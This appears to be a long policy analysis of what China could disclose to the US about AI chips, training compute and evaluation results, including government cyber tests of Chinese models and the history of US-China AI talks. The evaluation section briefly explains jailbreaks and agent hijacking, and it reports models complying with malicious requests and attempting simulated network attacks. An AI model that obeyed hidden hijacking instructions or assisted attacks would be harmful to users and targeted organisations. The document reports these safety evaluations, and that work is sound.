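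The dispute is some evidence of how Beijing would react to a request for chip locations. Beijing objected to possible tracking even though Washington had agreed to sell the chips and their presence in China was no secret. But the regulator treated tracking and remote shutdown as a single danger, and a government could reasonably accept one and refuse the other. The accusation also served Beijing's goal of getting Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the complaint was about disclosure.

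Tracking would also miss a growing share of China's computing power. An American law can require location checks in Nvidia's chips but not in Huawei's. As China replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, Washington would have to rely more on what Beijing reports or on outside estimates.

### What outsiders can already see

Much information about China's chips is available without a declaration. Satellites can photograph data centres under construction, and a site's power use puts an upper limit on how many chips it can run. Customs records and production data help analysts estimate how many chips entered the country or were made there, and listed companies report how much they spend on equipment. Journalists also uncover details. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor.

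These methods are better at measuring a site's size than at identifying its chips. A site that draws 100 megawatts could run about 71,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If the chips are all H100s, the site has about 71,000 H100-equivalents. If they are Ascend 950s that each use the same amount of power, it has about half as many, but could look the same from above.

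China's published totals don't show how many chips it has either, because its 300-exaflop target for 2025 could mean very different numbers of chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second on its ordinary circuits and about 495 trillion on its AI circuits, which round the numbers first. The target is therefore equivalent to about 4.5 million H100s by the first measure and 600,000 by the second, so Beijing can publish a figure like this at almost no risk.

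Estimates differ most on smuggled chips. CSET considers it indisputable that some AI chips are reaching China without permission, but says the exact volume is unknown. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Even if that number were exact, Epoch's range for smuggled chips means China's total could be anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million, and the smuggled share anywhere from under a fifth to over half. These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

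An accurate declaration would narrow that range more than any satellite could, especially if it listed chips by type. Washington could learn from it whether smuggling was a minor source of China's advanced chips or the main one, and use that to design its next export controls. China would therefore be tempted to declare too few chips. Outside estimates would probably expose a very large lie, such as a declared total of 500,000, but they could not distinguish 1.8 million from 2.4 million, so Washington would have to send inspectors or accept Beijing's figure.

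## What disclosure of training runs would expose

An account of a training run shows only what one developer did with a small part of China's chips. China has never published a list of all its chips, but Chinese AI companies have for years described their training runs in detail, often including facts that American companies keep secret. This is a problem for the weaker-side argument, because the weaker side has been disclosing more.

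### Notice, reports and methods

Suppose a Chinese developer plans to train a model on 10,000 chips for two months, and Beijing tells Washington well before the run starts. American officials would then know roughly when to expect the next model and how many chips the developer can spare for it. If the developer is renting the chips in Malaysia, American officials might also have time to stop the run by refusing the data centre a licence.

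Advance notice would also reveal failures. DeepSeek tried and failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips. If a treaty had required notice of that run, American officials would have seen that no model followed and learned something about the chips.

A report made after a training run comes too late for anyone to interrupt the run, but it could state how many operations the run took, which chips it used, and how efficiently it used them. Officials could use this to judge their export controls. If a Chinese lab trained a strong model on a few thousand weak chips, they might conclude that the controls were too loose.

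Disclosing methods mostly helps rival companies. An American lab can copy a better training method and run it on far more chips, while an export control officer can't do much with it. Moonshot says in its launch post on the Kimi website that its K3 model gets about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as its predecessor, K2. If no American lab had anything similar, keeping the method secret would in effect shrink America's seven-to-one lead in compute to 2.8 to one, and publishing it would restore the full lead. American labs may well have methods just as good, so Moonshot probably gave up less than that by publishing.

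### Estimating a run from two numbers

Outsiders can often estimate how much compute a run used even if the developer never states it. The usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. For mixture-of-experts models, the calculation includes only the parameters that are active for each token.

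DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Anyone who counted all 671 billion parameters would get an answer 18 times too high.

DeepSeek also published facts that nobody could have worked out from the model. It used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, including 2.664 million for the main stage, which lasted about 54 days. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs.

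A rival can work out DeepSeek's efficiency from these figures. Each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations a second. That is roughly a third of an H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision and a sixth of its rated speed at 8-bit precision, which DeepSeek used for part of the work. An American official could then estimate what another Chinese lab might do with a known number of H800s. But the official would learn almost nothing about China's total stock, because the 2,048 chips are about 0.1% of the 2 million H100-equivalents that China probably had a year later.

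The rule of thumb covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This omission hardly matters for V3, because everything after pre-training and the extension to longer texts took only 5,000 chip-hours, but it matters more for later models. DeepSeek reported in a 2025 paper in Nature that turning V3's base model into R1, its reasoning model, cost $294,000, or about 5 percent of the cost of V3. The share may be much higher for models that learn to use software. 许 (2026) reports in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* that Moonshot created more than 51 million temporary computer environments while training and testing K3, but outsiders can't tell from that number how much compute the practice used.

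### What the newer reports leave out

DeepSeek still publishes the two numbers needed to apply the rule. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, the larger of two models. That is about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as V3. DeepSeek also describes its methods in detail, including how many times one algorithm repeats a step and how much time a new component adds to part of the training.

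Unlike the V3 report, the V4 report has no section on computing clusters and no table of chip-hours and costs in its introduction. If V4-Pro trained on H800s at the same speed as V3, it needed about 7.9 million chip-hours. That could mean 2,048 chips for more than five months or 10,000 chips for about 33 days, and a reader can't tell which from the number of operations.

Moonshot no longer discloses even the token count. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for K2, which implies about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. For K3, Moonshot published a 47-page technical report but did not disclose the total number of tokens, the number or type of chips, or the chip-hours, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. The article's guess is that Moonshot had thousands of H100-generation chips and no large installation of Nvidia's newest racks.

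A company that releases a model's weights also reveals the model's size. When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, it had not said how many parameters were active, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted. Eleven days later it released the weights and a configuration file describing the model's structure. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) uses that file to report that K3 has 93 layers and uses 16 of 896 sub-networks for each token, with about 104 billion active parameters.

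| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | Not published | 9.7 × 10^24 with K2's token count, 2.1 × 10^25 with V4-Pro's |

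If Moonshot's token count was between those of K2 and V4-Pro, the omission leaves its training compute uncertain by about a factor of two. Moonshot would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, almost five times as many as DeepSeek used.

If the weaker-side argument is right, Chinese companies should hide their chips first, because Washington can restrict chips. Both companies do now disclose less about the chips they use. Moonshot's silence about tokens looks more like ordinary commercial secrecy, because a token count would help another lab planning a similar model more than it would help an export control official. But two companies are too few to establish a trend.

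### Why companies publish

A shortage of compute can give a company a practical reason to release a model openly, as it did for Moonshot with K3. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that releasing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own hardware, so K3 can spread much further than Moonshot's chips would allow.

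Moonshot can also earn money this way. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate commercial agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Large commercial products that use the model must display its name.

Companies also like to show how much they can do with limited chips. DeepSeek stressed the low cost of V3. Moonshot (月之暗面) wrote in its release statement, *Kimi K3开放日*, that it had achieved its 2.5-fold gain without abundant compute. A small nuclear arsenal is a weakness to hide, but a lab that trains a good model on few chips looks clever, and investors may expect it to do even better with more.

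Technical reports probably also help with recruitment, since they give researchers public credit for work that would otherwise stay inside the company. Chinese companies have official encouragement as well. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presented models like K3 as affordable help for less developed countries.

A company can act on any of these motives without disclosing everything. Moonshot has not released all of K3's training data, its reward models (which score a model's answers during training) or its full training process. It does publish speed tests on Nvidia chips such as the H20 and H200, so it is willing to mention hardware when this makes its software look good.

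### The dispute over American models' outputs

Disclosing training data could do a Chinese company the most legal harm. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this at DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting millions of Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that it had trained the base model on web pages, some of which may contain text written by AI.

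Distillation is a normal technique. DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from one of its own R1 models, and it trained V4's final models to imitate specialist models it had also built. The dispute is about whose model is the teacher and whether its owner agreed.

Published reports can't settle this. DeepSeek describes V4's data as more than 32 trillion "diverse and high-quality tokens", which fits either side's account. A full record of the data's sources could clear a company or provide evidence for sanctions against it. Even a company that had never copied anything on purpose might hesitate to disclose such a record, since its web data almost certainly includes some text generated by American models.

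Naming chips has become riskier for similar reasons. DeepSeek could mention its H800s fairly safely in 2024, because Nvidia had been allowed to sell them in China until late 2023. A company that disclosed training on smuggled chips would publish evidence against its suppliers, and one that disclosed renting chips abroad would show Washington which rental arrangements to examine under the November 2026 rule.

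### Beijing's draft controls

The Chinese government may also limit what its companies can publish. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Licensing would be simpler for open-source exports, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

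The strictest rules concern the state's own secrets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft rules would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

The exemption covers what Chinese companies have already published about V3, V4 and K3. It would not automatically cover a new method, which isn't public until someone publishes it. If the method is on the list, the company might first need a licence, even if only a simplified one. The draft could therefore let Beijing review technical reports before publication, whereas companies have so far published them on their own initiative. It might also encourage companies to publish before final rules take effect. The public consultation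 closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the draft came out.

Chinese officials have discussed going further. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that they had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, some of them not yet released.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reported that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and not aimed at any country. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as software that writes its own malicious code. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times gave another reason, which is that China used to depend on imported technology but now exports it too, so it has to stop core technologies from leaking. This reasoning suits a country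 protecting a technological lead. If it drives policy, China could publish less about training as its models improve, which is the opposite of what the weaker-side argument predicts.

### American companies publish less

The leading American companies already behave this way. They rarely state how much compute a model used. The rule of thumb is little help in estimating it, because they don't publish weights or token counts either. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. An American analyst can calculate V4-Pro's pre-training compute in a minute, but a Chinese analyst has no comparable way to check a figure for Claude.

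METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers include Chinese labs, and a Chinese official might make much the same argument for withholding information from Washington.

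American companies have recently disclosed more about their compute and training. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic began reporting how it divides its compute among different uses. In November, OpenAI published a curve showing how its models' pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, had fallen since GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own curve in December, including three unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) described such curves as among the most sensitive information that leading labs hold.

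These curves show how fast a lab is improving without revealing its methods. Chinese technical reports instead explain the methods behind models that their developers have already released. Each side publishes the information that is least harmful for it to reveal. An American lab with the best methods has the most to lose from describing them. A Chinese lab that needs other people's chips to spread its model benefits more from explaining how the model was made.

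### A company's choice and a government's promise

Chinese technical reports do not show that Beijing would agree to report training runs. DeepSeek decides which models to describe and when, and it can leave out chip-hours next time without breaking any agreement. A government commitment would have to cover models that nobody planned to release, including military ones, and failed runs, which companies have little reason to advertise. It would still apply even if relations with Washington worsened.

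Advance notice of a training run is the form of disclosure hardest to compare with anything China already does. Satellites would detect the missile launches China announces even without notice, but they can't show whether a data centre's chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Washington would therefore learn something new from such notice.

Reporting compute after a model's release would be much easier for China. The government could collect the figures DeepSeek already publishes and add the token count for K3, and the United States would learn little it could use against China. The government might still refuse on principle, particularly if American companies withheld the same figures.

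How much China would have to report also depends on the threshold. At 10^26 operations, V4-Pro would be about ten times too small to count, at least in pre-training, and K3 would almost certainly fall short too. So would most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Beijing could accept such a threshold now and have few runs to declare, but a threshold low enough to cover V4-Pro would also require American companies to report figures they have kept secret for years.

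## What disclosure of evaluation results would expose

American officials can download China's many open-weight models and test them, so Washington needs Beijing's help less for evaluation results than for any other kind of AI information. The weaker-side argument is therefore less convincing for test results than for chips, though that depends on what a test measures and whether the model is public.

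### What a government would want to hide

General capability scores show how well a model handles tasks such as programming, mathematics and science questions. Hardly anyone hides a good score, though a company looking for customers may want to hide a poor one. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, publicised K3's results in *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) four days after Moonshot launched the model. Some test questions have to stay secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

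Governments usually have more reason to hide a high score than a low one on tests of dangerous abilities, which measure how much a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computers. No government would gain by announcing that its country's best model can help an amateur make a pathogen, whereas a low score reassures everyone. In cyber operations, an army might want to hide either result, since a rival that learned of a high score would strengthen its defences and one that learned of a low score could relax. Publishing the test itself can also be dangerous, because a good biology test contains questions that a would-be attacker would need answered. The biology test in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is private, presumably for this reason.

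Developers have more reason to hide poor results from safeguard tests, which check whether a model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it. A full account of the method would include the jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Safeguard tests also cover agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and a model that reads it while doing a job carries them out. If Beijing told Washington which hijacking attacks worked on the models Chinese ministries used, American spies could try them.

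Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's network. Their details are sensitive, especially who the victim was, which flaw the agent used and who was at fault. But a government can often warn others about the flaw without naming the victim.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025. Its staff tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, by downloading the model's weights and running them on CAISI's own cloud servers instead of using Zhipu's service, so the company couldn't see the questions or adjust the answers. They also reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly.

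The first of these evaluations, in September 2025, compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when testers used a jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's most secure model was also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow a hijacker's instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Two months later, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far.

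To compare models that differ in what they do well, CAISI estimates an ability level for each model and a difficulty level for each task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On CAISI's scale, every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

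| Chinese model and date of report | General ability | Cyber ability | Cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind the American frontier | Estimated 32% on hacking puzzles, against 71% for GPT-5.5 | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Refused most openly malicious questions, but never refused to build an attack |
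| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Not covered | 32% on ExploitBench, against 76% for the top American models | Did not stop it from attempting attacks |

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI found a wider gap because it used different tests, including private ones, and chose them before seeing any results. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. If Beijing declared its companies' own scores, Washington would have good reason to run its own tests. Government testers don't fully agree with each other either. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber ability.

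The British and American governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

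The testers also told K3 to attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no one defending it.

GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August, was much better at this kind of work. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu said the model scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Japan's AI Safety Institute has since found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That fits Zhipu's claim, since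 GLM-5.2 had scored between 21 and 24 percent on ExploitBench in the government tests. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has seen so far from an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

### Blame, restriction and the Chinese response

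American politicians have used these results against China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the first DeepSeek evaluation in a warning against relying on foreign AI. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report comparing Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American carriers installed and Congress later paid to remove. The committee also warned that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, so anyone who accepts the warning can distrust a Chinese model even after it passes every test.

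A high capability score can do as much political damage as a poor safety score. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls Chinese advanced AI a serious and growing threat. The Trump administration already appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models when Zhipu published GLM-5.3's cyber scores, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

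The fear that Washington would exploit test results is therefore reasonable. But China could not have prevented any of this by refusing to disclose, because the American testers got their results from the models themselves.

Beijing does not appear to have replied officially to the American tests. Zhipu has disclosed more since the tests, though possibly for other reasons. CAISI noted in July that the company had published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability, agent hijacking or safeguards. In August Zhipu published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish security checks. It also limited the most sensitive functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

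Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, favours exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into assessment frameworks that the United States defines alone (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Her objection is consistent with China's long-standing demand for consultation between equals.

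### What outsiders still can't test

Outside testers learn less about a model before its weights are public. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. If Beijing restricted foreign access to China's most advanced models, as officials have discussed, Washington would know much less about them unless Beijing or the developers shared information.

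Military models are even harder to judge from outside. Zhipu says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its cyber skills through further training. If that training raised ExploitBench scores from under 25 percent to 54 percent within two months, China's army could secretly do something similar with any open-weight model. Tests of the public version would then give only a lower bound on what the army might have.

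Outsiders also can't fully test the safeguards that protect ordinary users of a Chinese company's service. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it did not measure any filters that Zhipu adds to its website. Anyone who downloads the weights can avoid such filters and train the model to stop refusing. Outsiders learn about a developer's private tests and near misses only if the developer reports them.

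### What China already requires and publishes

Chinese developers already have to give their government some test results. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not their test results. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese regulators are mainly concerned with whether a model produces politically forbidden content, so Washington would learn little about weapons from those results.

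China's guidance on the worst AI risks is public. Its AI Safety Governance Framework sorts AI risks into categories and recommends countermeasures. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) lists a third version of the framework in September 2026. That same month, it reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to biological risks and loss of control. According to the same publication, China also has guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. These documents show what officials worry about, but not how any particular model performs.

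The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It put one model in its safest category, three at low risk and nine at medium risk; the other two were presumably worse. It left the models' names out of most of its reported results. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT later found insufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks in most of the coding models it tested, and that in February 2026 it extended its tests to deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

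Leaving out the names lets a state body admit a weakness without revealing to rivals which company is responsible. This protects open-weight models less, because a foreign tester could repeat the tests and identify the weak ones.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, has gone further. It worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing the most serious AI risks, with yellow lines for early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. In 2025 it reported that none of the recent models it had tested had crossed a red line. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and persuasion.

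Concordia AI, an organisation based in Beijing, publishes results from a platform that monitors cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks across 15 leading developers from China and abroad, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In August 2026 Concordia reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The Chinese government has so far let it publish bad news of this kind.

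Company promises have produced less information. China Daily reports that seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, but DeepSeek did not join the second round. Other Chinese companies signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024, and none had fulfilled them when AI Frontiers published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* One possible reason is that testing takes computing power, which Chinese labs are short of.

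By late 2026, at least two Chinese developers had published tests of dangerous abilities. Zhipu tested for cyberattacks, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for a wider set of risks. At least three American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) publish such tests regularly, and their reports usually cover more dangers than the Chinese ones. The tests listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) include questions about viruses and about fixing mistakes in laboratory work, with human experts' scores for comparison. American companies don't disclose everything either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes their safety frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

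### A danger to both countries

The nuclear analogy is weakest for biological risk. Declaring China's warhead total would not make either country safer from terrorists. But suppose a Chinese test showed that an open-weight model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The model would endanger both countries, because people anywhere could already have downloaded it and neither government could recall it. China would gain little by hiding the result, apart from avoiding blame, and it could warn Washington while withholding the test questions and answers that would help an attacker.

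Cyber results are more like military secrets. Zhipu says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in Linux, which runs servers in both countries. Programmers everywhere can fix a flaw if Zhipu reports it, but an intelligence agency that keeps the flaw secret can use it to break into a rival's computers until someone else finds it. Like the location of a missile, an unreported flaw loses much of its military value once the rival knows about it.

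An overall cyber score reveals much less, and a high one may deter attacks, as displaying missiles does. Chinese companies have willingly advertised theirs. The security firm 360 said in June that its system for finding software flaws was as good as Mythos, though nobody had independently verified the claim.

Beijing may be more cautious than its companies. The export controls it proposed in October would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). If officials apply the rules strictly, companies might have to withhold their most capable cyber models, which would leave outsiders with fewer models to test.

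Washington is also secretive about the cyber abilities of its best models. In May 2026 CAISI agreed to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Carvao 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). A presidential order in June began to set up a classified process for cyber evaluations (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). Even the public comparison with K3 did not name the top American models (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

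Test methods are easier to share than results. According to NIST, CAISI (now CAISSI) is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. Beijing can therefore read much of the American approach without offering anything in return.

If the two countries exchanged results equally for models already on the market, China would probably learn more than the United States, which has the stronger models. American testers can download the best Chinese models, but Chinese testers can't download Claude or GPT and must use them through the companies' services, with added safeguards that can lower the models' scores. CAISI measured the American models' full cyber ability on non-public versions without those safeguards.

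## How Beijing has behaved in AI talks since 2024

Chinese and American officials have been discussing AI since 2024, so there is direct evidence on the analogy's last premise, that Beijing decides about AI as it did about warheads. That evidence is limited, despite the many summits. There is no public record of either government formally asking the other for chip counts, details of training runs or test results, so neither country's willingness to provide them has been tested. But China has responded to several smaller requests, and its responses differ in some ways from its nuclear diplomacy.

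### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Biden administration sent a large delegation that wanted to discuss the most extreme risks. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace agrees with McGuire that the delegations were mismatched.

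In its statement after the meeting, China said it had objected strongly to American restrictions, including those on AI chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. It still called the talks "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, which also included the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator.

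Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Chinese strategists have long held a similar view of the nuclear test ban.

China also behaved differently in Geneva from how it behaves about its warheads, in that it named something it wanted and that Washington could have granted. Carnegie mentions a possible "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its chip controls and China would make stronger safety commitments. Carnegie wants Washington to reject any such deal in 2026, as happened in 2024. Even that deal would have produced promises about safety and not necessarily any data. Still, it suggests that China may cooperate on AI in return for concessions, whereas Beijing has never said what it would accept in return for disclosing its warhead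 numbers.

### The promise on nuclear weapons

Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not make such decisions by itself.

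Analysts disagree about where the agreement came from. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, credits the Geneva dialogue. If that is right, the dialogue was more useful than the American participants felt it was. Kimmel writes that the two governments also launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, which may have contributed to the agreement.

The agreement provides transparency about intentions, which Beijing also prefers in nuclear policy. China's promise to the United States resembles its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Neither country had to reveal how its command system works, and the White House announcement did not mention any checks. An outsider can't easily tell whether a computer plays a part in a launch decision.

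The governments then held no formal talks on AI risk until 2026. Geopolitechs described the Trump administration as "relatively lukewarm" about restarting them and more interested in chip controls, so the gap is weak evidence that China was reluctant to talk.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. He did not say what it would cover. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would work on a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

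Trump was less enthusiastic. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing. By then the Chinese government had formally announced the dialogue, but the White House had not. On nuclear weapons, by contrast, Washington usually asks for talks and Beijing declines. McGuire, who is deeply suspicious of Chinese motives, agrees that Beijing had long wanted an AI dialogue, but thinks Beijing saw it as a way to get American technology.

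The negotiators also changed. Researchers at Fudan University cited a Reuters report that trade officials were now coordinating AI issues on both sides. The researchers considered this practical, since the trade teams already met often, and predicted that the dialogue would move towards export controls and the governance of models.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks of the summit, but they took about 18 weeks to start. It is unclear which side caused the delay. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported in early September that officials were preparing the first talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

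### The incident channel

On 20 September, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, Bessent proposed that the US and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

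Beijing said little about the talks at first. Li Chenggang, a Chinese trade negotiator, called them "not bad". The official Chinese summary, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), dealt mainly with trade and ended with one sentence confirming that the two sides had also discussed AI. It did not mention the American proposal.

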